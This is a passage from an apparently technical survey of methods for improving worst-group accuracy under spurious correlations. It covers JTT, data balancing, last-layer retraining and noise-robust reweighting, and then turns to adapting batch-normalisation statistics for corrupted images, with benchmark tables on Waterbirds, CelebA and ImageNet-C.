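$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{R^2}{d}\,\alpha_g n_g\right), \qquad \alpha_g = \frac{n_g/\Delta_g^2}{\sum_h n_h/\Delta_h^2},$$

where $C$ stands for a constant that may differ between the upper and lower bounds. Because the bounds otherwise match, the formula shows how the error really depends on the adjustment, not just on how loose a proof happens to be.

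Take 200 training examples, of which 10 belong to the minority. The table gives $\alpha_g n_g$, and a higher number means a lower error.

| Targets | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for both groups | 180.5 | 0.5 |
| Scaled by the inverse of each group's share | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The adjustment raises the minority's number 19-fold and lowers the majority's by the same factor. Whether the majority's error rises noticeably depends on $R^2/d$. Both errors are close to zero if the signal is strong enough, but average accuracy falls if it is weak. In their simulations, increasing the minority's margin beyond this point made the majority the worst group.

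With adjusted targets, an $L_2$ penalty changes only the constants in the bounds. The penalty is important for ordinary weights, but adjusted targets change where training ends even without one. In the simulations, a stronger penalty still reduced worst-group error somewhat.

For $n$ training examples, the analysis needs on the order of $n^2$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of the $n^3$ needed by that of Wang and colleagues. For a training set the size of Waterbirds, that is about 23 million instead of 110 billion. Lai and Muthukumar leave open whether a method that does not favour small parameters could balance the two groups better.

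## Data balancing and last-layer retraining: simpler rivals to reweighting

JTT needs an extra training run to find the examples that it upweights. A developer can also rebalance the data directly, using only the class or group labels. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested four ways to do this:

- Class subsampling deletes random examples from the larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest.
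- Group subsampling does the same with groups.
- Class reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that, on average, every class is equally common in the training batches.
- Group reweighting does the same with groups. Sagawa and colleagues' balanced sampling works this way.

Group subsampling discards most of the data, keeping 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds (four groups of 56) and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

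Balancing the classes does not balance the groups. On Waterbirds, class subsampling keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and an equal number of the 3,682 landbirds. On average, this leaves 56 landbirds on water and 1,057 on land, while the waterbirds are split the other way, with 56 on land and 1,057 on water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the images, as it did before subsampling.

### Balancing compared with JTT and group DRO

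Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, running each combination five times. They chose the best one by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. For the last column, they chose only among models with a weak $L_2$ penalty and no early stopping.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularisation |
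|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 64.2 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
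| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

Results on MultiNLI show how much these figures can vary by chance. The dataset's three classes are almost the same size, so class subsampling deletes only 309 of its 206,175 examples, and class reweighting changes almost nothing. Both methods are nearly identical to ERM, yet the scores for the three range from 64.9% to 68.0%. A gap of two or three points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

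JTT's average lead over ERM is 0.6 points in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 16.2 in Liu and colleagues'. Most of the difference comes from a better ERM baseline, which reached 79.7% on CelebA, against 47.2% for Liu and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, with batch sizes from 2 to 128 and several strong penalties, but later comparisons still put ERM between 47% and 63% there. The finding that JTT adds almost nothing to ERM therefore depends on an unusually strong baseline.

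The comparison with class reweighting is more informative, because both methods train without group labels and went through the same search. They are within half a point of each other on three datasets. On CelebA, class reweighting is 7.3 points ahead, although JTT's five runs there had a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

This suggests that much of JTT's gain comes from balancing the classes. On CivilComments, JTT and class reweighting improve on ERM by almost the same amount. JTT's error set consists mostly of toxic comments on CivilComments and mostly of blond people on CelebA. In Liu and colleagues' swap experiment, random images from the same groups worked about as well as the misclassified ones, which also suggests that the gain comes from the group proportions.

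Class balancing cannot explain all of JTT's improvement over ERM. In a two-class version of Colored MNIST, colour is a misleading clue to the digit, but the classes are about equally common, so reweighting by class would leave the data almost unchanged. The first model's errors, by contrast, help identify the images whose colour suggests the wrong digit. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists a worst-group accuracy of 3.4% for ERM and 67.3% for JTT on this dataset. Error-based weights are therefore most useful when the spurious correlation does not coincide with a class imbalance.

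When group labels are available, simple balancing performs almost as well as group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where group DRO leads by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there, since only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, but group subsampling deletes 96% of the data to break the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO leads on MultiNLI, and this lead is the best evidence in the comparison for choosing adaptive reweighting over plain balancing.

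Group subsampling's main advantages are speed and simplicity. Its median epoch took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for JTT, and it has no settings beyond those of ERM. It still needs group labels for validation. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points, the smallest drop among the seven methods, while JTT's fell by 19.7.

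### Behaviour over long training

During long training, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then fell under class reweighting, group reweighting and group DRO. It stayed stable under group subsampling, especially on Waterbirds. Of a possible 360 epochs on that dataset, the best models trained for 3 with group reweighting, 6 with group DRO and about 175 with group subsampling.

The last column of the table shows the same pattern. With weak regularisation, group reweighting lost 12 points and group subsampling lost only 1.5. This agrees with the theory for linear models, in which positive weights do not move the maximum-margin classifier but deleting examples can, because the deleted examples may include those closest to the boundary.

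Deleting examples helps only if it breaks the spurious correlation. Idrissi and colleagues describe both kinds of subsampling as more stable over time, but class subsampling lost 8.5 points under weak regularisation. Even with the best settings, it did worse than ERM on average, and they advise against using it.

They also argue that group reweighting with early stopping resembles group subsampling. If a majority group has $N$ examples, the expected number of different ones that training has used after $k$ random draws from the group is

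$$N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k\right].$$

On Waterbirds, the model draws about 3,600 times from the 3,498 images of landbirds on land in three epochs. By then it has seen about 64% of these images, but it has seen each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land more than 60 times. For CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues put the share at 44% after three epochs, but the formula gives about 44% after one epoch and more than 80% after three, so the resemblance is weaker there.

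### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. If ERM learns useful features but combines them badly, refitting this layer may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023). Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

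1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Take a set $B$ of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of these examples.

For two classes labelled 1 and −1, the last step is a logistic regression:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot \phi(x_i)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

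where $\phi(x_i)$ is the vector of features, and other penalties can replace the squared length of $w$. In a ResNet-50, $w$ has about 2,000 entries, while the whole network has more than 20 million parameters. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough.

Experiments in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) support the idea that the last layer is often the weak point. ProME trains a network to do equally well on two automatically chosen halves of the data, then refits the last layer. On Waterbirds, four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy before refitting but by only 1.3 points afterwards. Refitting raised the variant without the penalty for unequal performance from 73.0% to 90.7%, so its features already contained the information required for accurate classification.

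DFR's published worst-group accuracies are 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 70.1% on CivilComments, which are 6.2, 7.2 and 0.8 points above JTT's. DFR also reduces average accuracy less than JTT does. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists DFR's average accuracies as 96.7% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA, both more than three points above JTT's.

JTT uses the validation set's group labels only to choose its settings, while DFR also uses them to build a balanced set on which it refits the last layer. The balanced set contains 532 images for Waterbirds, where the two smallest validation groups have 133 images each, and 728 for CelebA, where the smallest group has 182. For a developer who already has these labels, refitting the last layer looks like a better use of them than tuning JTT.

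However, if waterbirds on land were as rare as they are in the training set, annotators would have to label about 11,400 images to find 133 of them. JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, so it may be the better option when group labels are very scarce.

#### Using training data for the last layer

Refitting on balanced training data would avoid the need for a large validation set. Wang and colleagues tried this with ProME's features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% after refitting on training data and 92.5% after refitting on validation data. On CelebA, the gap was 1.8 points. They attribute CelebA's smaller gap to the size of its smallest training group, which is far larger than that of Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST, the gap shrank towards zero as the smallest group grew.

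Group size is probably not the whole explanation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* lists DFR with training data at 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, which reverses the order of the two datasets. Another possible cause is that the network has already fitted the training images, so their features may make the classes look easier to separate than they are on new images. The size of this effect would depend on how the network was trained.

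Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network with ERM, then refits the last layer with larger weights on the examples that the network predicts poorly. Refitting requires no group labels, but choosing the settings still does. JTT also upweights poorly predicted examples, but AFR retrains only one layer, so it avoids a second full training run. AFR's worst-group accuracy is 90.4% on Waterbirds, well above JTT's, but its 82.0% on CelebA and 68.7% on CivilComments are within a point of JTT's.

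### Mislabelled examples in the error set

If an annotator has labelled a landbird on land as a waterbird, JTT's briefly trained first model will probably predict "landbird". This prediction is correct but disagrees with the recorded label, so JTT adds the image to the error set and upweights it with the wrong label.

The size of the problem depends on how many labels are wrong. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which the background matches the bird, and suppose the first model follows the background with probability $1-\epsilon$. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* shows that, with correct labels, the share of the error set in which the background is misleading is

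$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%. The true figure for JTT's error set on Waterbirds was about 46%, because the first model also misclassified many waterbirds on water.

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the first model behaves as before, mislabelled examples make up 60% of the error set, and correctly labelled ones with a misleading background make up only 29%. With an upweight factor of 100, about 57% of the enlarged training set would have the wrong label. A smaller factor would do less damage, but it would also help the rare groups less.

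Label noise also keeps some rare examples out of the error set. When a waterbird on land is mislabelled "landbird", its label matches its background, so the first model appears to classify it correctly. The mislabelled example also reinforces the spurious correlation.

#### Removing outliers

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried to clean the error set before upweighting it. They took the activations $h$ from the layer before the class scores and measured how far each example was from the mean $\mu_y$ of its labelled class:

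$$M = \sqrt{(h-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (h-\mu_y)}.$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the class's activations, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the class varies a lot. Chen and colleagues treated examples beyond a statistical cut-off as outliers and removed the misclassified ones from the error set.

They tested this with BERT on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

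| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.8 (0.2) | 48.6 (0.7) | 84.9 (0.1) | 72.0 (1.0) |
| JTT | 86.8 (0.2) | 50.5 (3.5) | 83.0 (0.2) | 75.5 (1.5) |
| JTT without outliers | 87.4 (0.1) | 50.2 (2.8) | 83.0 (0.3) | 77.3 (0.4) |

Removing outliers improved worst-group performance on MultiNLI by 1.8 points and average performance on FEVER by 0.6 points. Both gains were statistically significant, but worst-group performance on FEVER did not improve.

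To check the filter, Chen and colleagues read 100 outliers and 100 other training examples from each dataset. On FEVER they found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and one among the others. One claim labelled "supports" gave a song's release year as 1968, although the evidence gave 1998. On MultiNLI the counts were 10 and 4. The filter therefore finds wrong labels more often than chance would, but most of the examples it removes are labelled correctly.

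The outliers were also connected only indirectly to the group that improved. They came almost entirely from the "supports" and "entailment" classes, while the worst group on MultiNLI, neutral pairs with negation, lost hardly any examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the outliers had distorted the boundaries between classes.

#### Weights that do not depend on errors

*Optimal Transport Reweighting* introduces POTER, which weights training examples by comparing them with a reference set of validation examples that have correct class and group labels, instead of using the first model's errors. Within each class, POTER calculates how to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution with the smallest average squared distance between pretrained features. An example's score $f_i$ is high if giving it more weight would increase this average. Its training weight is proportional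 to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are.

A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" still looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets a high score and a low weight. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) after random flips of the training labels. KNN-RAD, an earlier method, corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, then refits the last layer.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
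|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

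AFR loses nearly 30 points on Waterbirds at 10% label noise, as one would expect from error-based weights. Group DRO loses almost 18 points, even though it trains with group labels. One reason may be that mislabelled examples from a large group can outnumber the real members of a small one. If a developer forms the groups from the recorded labels, 10% noise moves about 350 landbirds into the group "waterbird on land", which keeps only about 50 real waterbirds.

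These tests did not include JTT, but JTT has been tested on Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong by design. A classifier that reads every digit correctly would score about 75% on this dataset. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 53.5% for AFR, so label noise does not always make an error set useless. Colour matches the class for only 80% of the training images, so JTT should need a much smaller upweight factor on Colored MNIST than on Waterbirds.

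KNN-RAD did worse when only the minority groups had noisy labels. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, POTER reached 78.3%.

POTER's advantage depends on a clean validation set with group labels. Its reference set included both common and rare groups in the test with random flips, but only rare groups in the test with noise in the minority groups. A developer would have to know or guess the type of noise to make the same choice.

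### Rankings across datasets

A method that does well on Waterbirds may not do well elsewhere. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared methods on six datasets in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, taking many of the baseline results from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, *Change is Hard*. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings.

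| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Colored MNIST | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 66.8 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 72.2 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 70.6 | 76.0 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 72.9 | 71.5 | 65.8 |
| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 76.8 |

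LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples. PDE starts with a small group-balanced set and gradually adds more data. SCER, Park and colleagues' own method, penalises a classifier for relying on features that differ between groups of the same class.

PDE beats group DRO by nearly 12 points on Waterbirds but scores below ERM on MetaShift and MultiNLI. Tuning may explain part of this reversal, because PDE's Waterbirds and CelebA scores come from its own paper, while Park and colleagues ran it on MetaShift and MultiNLI themselves. SCER scores highest on every dataset, but its developers ran the comparison.

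Resampling is more consistent. It stays within about three points of group DRO on five datasets and trails it by 3.7 points on MultiNLI. This broadly agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' result. A developer who cannot test many methods would risk little by starting with resampling.

The older methods all performed poorly when Park and colleagues removed one minority group from Colored MNIST's training data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 44.1% for group DRO and 16.3% for resampling, because weighting cannot replace missing examples, while SCER reached 59.6%.

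In some applications, almost every group in deployment is new. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, treated each product reviewer as a group and tested on reviewers absent from training. On Amazon reviews, an ERM model's accuracy on the worst reviewer was 24.0% among reviewers seen in training and 12.0% among new ones. They argue that the worst group in training need not resemble the worst group in deployment, so their method upweights many groups according to their accuracy rank, rather than mainly the worst one.

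### Current results

The next table lists published worst-group accuracies, in per cent, from ProME and *Optimal Transport Reweighting*. LEIA adjusts a trained network's class scores along the feature directions where its errors are concentrated. XRM trains two networks on different halves of the data, infers groups from each network's confident mistakes on the other's half, and passes those groups to group DRO.

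| Method | Data with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 |
| LEIA | Validation | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | Validation | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
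| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

JTT is no longer among the leading methods, but learning from a first model's mistakes is still competitive. XRM does this without group labels and comes within 0.3 points of group DRO on average. LEIA also starts from errors and has the second-highest score on CivilComments.

Small differences in this table mean little, because most of the figures come from the methods' own papers. For example, Group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% here, 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' tests and 78.6% in Park and colleagues' table. ProME's lead on CivilComments is larger than the differences at the top of the other two columns, but that result also comes from a single research group.

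#### Large pretrained models

The image results above mostly use ResNet-50, and the text results use BERT, both small by current standards. *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) tests last-layer methods on frozen DINOv2 networks, which were trained to extract image features without labels. The small network has 21 million parameters and the giant one has 1.1 billion. The table compares ordinary logistic regression on their features with DFR, which balances the groups. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for Animals, where they are worst-class accuracy.

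| Dataset | Small, ordinary | Small, DFR | Giant, ordinary | Giant, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7 | 74.9 | 77.7 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 73.9 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0 | 54.5 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| MetaShift, Animals | 63.2 | 72.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 |

Better features account for much of the gain on Waterbirds, where the giant network's ordinary classifier beats DFR on the small network. Balancing adds only 3.6 points to the giant network there, compared with 17.7 for the small one. Spawrious, which contains pictures of dogs with misleading backgrounds, has an easier and a harder version. Balancing still adds more than 12 points to the giant network on both, so larger pretrained models do not make balancing unnecessary. On cats and dogs, balancing slightly lowers accuracy at both network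 sizes.

Rammohan and colleagues report JTT only with ResNet-50, so their results do not show how well error-based weights would work with DINOv2. Those weights could be less useful with a stronger first classifier. If it classifies most rare examples correctly, a larger share of its remaining errors should be mislabelled or ambiguous images, and upweighting those would do little for the rare groups.

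## Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics on corrupted images

If all the training photographs are clear, reweighting them cannot prepare a network for fog, but BN adaptation can use unlabelled foggy photographs.

### AdaBN

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed the method as Adaptive Batch Normalization (AdaBN) in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They hypothesised that a network's weights hold what it has learned about the labels, while its batch-normalisation statistics reflect where the data came from.

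To check the idea about the statistics, they took images of the same classes from two sources, Caltech-256 and Bing's image search, and ran them through a network pre-trained on ImageNet. For each batch of 64 images, they recorded the means and variances in one layer. A linear classifier could identify a batch's source from these statistics almost perfectly. The two sources formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers, so AdaBN replaces the statistics throughout the network. The experiment is weaker evidence for the idea about the weights, because the images came from 256 classes and any trace of a single class would mostly have averaged out within a batch.

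The table gives some of their results. The first three rows give accuracy in per cent. The satellite rows, where the task was to mark clouds, give the overlap between the predicted and true cloud areas as a percentage of their combined area.

| Training images | New images | Stored statistics | AdaBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Webcam | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| Bing | Caltech-256 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| Caltech-256 | Bing | 35.1 | 35.2 |
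| GF2 satellite | GF1 satellite | 39.0 | 64.5 |
| GF2 satellite | Tianhui satellite | 14.5 | 29.7 |

The Amazon and webcam images belong to Office-31, a standard collection with three sources. The average gain across its six pairs of sources was only 1.2 points, and accuracy fell slightly on three of the pairs. The gain was far larger on the satellite images. The satellites' sensors produce images that differ in colour, texture and range of values, and a new mean and variance can correct much of this difference.

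### The procedure

In 2020 two groups independently applied the method to corrupted images. Nado and colleagues called their version prediction-time batch normalisation, because it recomputes the statistics for every batch just before making the predictions. Schneider and colleagues also allowed for cases with very few new images, by mixing the new statistics with the stored ones. The steps are otherwise the same:

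1. Collect $n$ unlabelled images from the new distribution, in random order.
2. Run them through the network as far as the first batch-normalisation layer. For each channel, compute the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ over all the images and positions.
3. If $n$ is small, mix these values with the stored ones.
4. Standardise the activations with the result, apply the old $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and continue to the next batch-normalisation layer.
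5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last such layer, then compute the class scores as usual.

The layers have to be corrected in this order because correcting one changes the activations that reach all the later ones. To do this in common software, a developer only has to switch the batch-normalisation layers to training mode and leave the rest of the network in evaluation mode. Schneider and colleagues warn that the images must be shuffled. Test files often come sorted by class, and the statistics of a batch containing only goldfish would reflect that class as well as the corruption, such as fog, that they are meant to capture.

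For step 3 they take a weighted average. If $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the stored statistics and the new ones have the weight $w = n/(N+n)$, the layer uses

$$\bar{\mu} = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The setting $N$ is a number of pseudo-samples, meaning that the stored statistics count as much as $N$ additional images would. With $N = 0$ the layer uses only the new statistics, and as $N$ grows the mixed statistics approach the stored ones. Schneider and colleagues recommend $N = 0$ when there are 100 or more new images, and a value between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32. This range agrees with their theoretical bound on the distance between the mixed and the true statistics.

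### One channel worked by hand

Suppose a channel has one activation per image and the images come from two equally common classes. The activations in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their mean is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The whole channel then has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. A classifier with its threshold at 0 is right 97.7% of the time, because each class mean is two standard deviations from the threshold.

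Now a new sensor changes every activation to $x' = 0.8 + 0.70x$. The class means move to 0.1 and 1.5, and both standard deviations shrink to 0.35. With the stored statistics the threshold stays at 0, which is below both class means. The classifier still gets nearly all of the upper class right but only 39% of the lower class, so its accuracy falls to about 69%.

The new activations have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of $0.70^2 \times 1.25 \approx 0.61$. Standardising with these values gives

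$$\frac{x' - 0.8}{\sqrt{0.6125}} = \frac{0.70\,x}{0.70\sqrt{1.25}} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1.25}},$$

exactly the number that the layer produced before the sensor changed. Accuracy returns to 97.7%, although nobody has labelled a single new image.

The same cancellation works for any change of the form $x' = ax + b$ with a positive $a$, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, identify this as the best case for the method and add the condition that $a$ and $b$ must be the same for every image and every position in the channel.

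Some real changes come close to this case. If a new camera multiplies all pixel values by one constant and adds another, each output channel of the convolution before the first batch-normalisation layer is also scaled and shifted by constants, because a convolution takes weighted sums of pixels. The layer then removes the change, and the rest of the network receives what it would have received from the old camera. Small differences remain at the edges of the image and wherever pixels reach their maximum or minimum value.

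Mixing the new statistics with the stored ones corrects only part of the shift. The table uses $N = 16$ and assumes that the new images have exactly the mean and variance of the new distribution.

| New images $n$ | Mixed mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.4% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 72.0% |
| 8 | 0.27 | 84.1% |
| 16 | 0.40 | 90.2% |
| 64 | 0.64 | 96.6% |

Mixing is needed because the mean of a small sample differs from the true mean. With $N = 0$, the standard error of the mean is 0.28 for 8 images and 0.14 for 32. An error of that size lowers accuracy by 3.5 points with 8 images and by about one point with 32. With a single image and $N = 0$, the layer would subtract the activation from itself and always output zero.

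A convolutional network is less fragile because one image supplies many activations per channel. In a ResNet-50 with the usual input size, each channel has 12,544 activations per image in the first batch-normalisation layer, but only 49 in the last. They also all come from the same image, so their mean depends on what it shows.

### Results on ImageNet-C

Earlier tests on ImageNet-C required a network to classify each image without using the others. Schneider and colleagues argue that this requirement is too strict for many uses. A hospital's new scanner alters every scan in the same way, and a car's camera records the same kind of image for minutes in a sandstorm, so there is time to collect unlabelled examples.

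They estimated new statistics separately for each combination of corruption and severity. In the "partial" setting, the network received 8 images at a time, and they chose $N$ using four types of corruption that were not among the 15 in the test. In the "full" setting, the network had all 50,000 images of the combination, or 4,096 for networks other than the ordinary ResNet-50, and $N$ was 0. The table gives mCE, where lower is better. AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images to make a network more robust.

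| Network | Stored statistics | Partial (8 images) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

BN adaptation therefore adds to the gains from special training. Without retraining, the ordinary ResNet-50 with re-estimated statistics does about as well as one trained with DeepAugment that uses its stored statistics. However, the comparison is not quite equal, because only the adapted network uses information about the corruption.

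Re-estimating the statistics on corrupted images raises the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 39.2% to 50.7%. The model scores about 76% on clean images, so the new statistics recover a little under a third of the accuracy lost to the corruptions.

Schneider and colleagues found that the improvement holds across architectures. They tested all 25 pre-trained networks with batch normalisation in a standard software library, and mCE fell for every family, often by about 10 points. The gain vanished only for networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, possibly because those images already contained many such corruptions.

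Mixing a single image's statistics with the stored ones at $N = 16$ lowered the ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Without mixing, it took about 8 images to match the unadapted network, and 32 images gave most of the full gain.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) obtained similar results in concurrent work, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. They drew one random batch of 32 images for each corruption and severity and used its statistics for the whole test. The same pre-trained ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 64.9, achieving about four-fifths of the full gain. Schneider and colleagues got almost the same mCE, 65.0, from 8 images with mixing, so mixing appears to reduce the number of images needed when few are available.

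Nado and colleagues report an mCE of 60.28 for a ResNet-50 with batches of 100 images, about two points better than the 62.2 above. The difference is not evidence that small batches work better than the full set, because the groups used separately trained networks and, according to Schneider and colleagues, even storing the corrupted images as compressed files can change the scores.

### Networks without batch normalisation

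Schneider and colleagues trained two kinds of network that don't use stored statistics, which might seem a simpler way to avoid the harm those statistics do. One kind uses group normalisation, which standardises groups of channels within each image and so needs neither a batch nor stored values. The other uses Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that a deep network can train without normalisation layers. The table again gives mCE on ImageNet-C.

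| Type of network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| Group normalisation | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Batch normalisation, new statistics | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |

Both alternatives do somewhat better than batch normalisation with its stored statistics, but clearly worse than batch normalisation with re-estimated statistics. Schneider and colleagues infer that corruptions shift the activations in every kind of network. Batch normalisation stores the old means and variances separately, so a developer can replace them, while in the other networks the same information is part of the weights and is harder to correct.

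The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-10-C. The supplement to *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* reports accuracies of 72.3% for batch normalisation with stored statistics, 83.6% with new ones and 81.7% for the best version of group normalisation. A two-point lead may not justify the trouble of collecting a batch. The lead grew to five points when Burns and Steinhardt estimated the new statistics on images that had been randomly cropped and flipped, as the training images were. The stored statistics come from cropped and flipped images, so this makes the two sets of values more comparable.

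### Calibration

A classifier also gives a probability for its answer, and under distribution shift that probability is often far too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the problem. It sorts the predictions into bins $B_i$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|.$$

If a network is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, its ECE is 30 points. Burns and Steinhardt measured it before and after replacing the statistics:

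| Dataset | ECE, stored statistics | ECE, new statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 25.0 | 15.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 30.9 | 12.9 |

Nado and colleagues were mainly interested in calibration, and had found that Brier scores were worse when activations fell outside the training range. Replacing the statistics brought the activations back into that range, and the Brier scores improved. On ImageNet-C the network became slightly less confident, and at any given level of confidence it was right more often. This matters because a network can also achieve a low ECE by guessing at random and reporting suitably low confidence.

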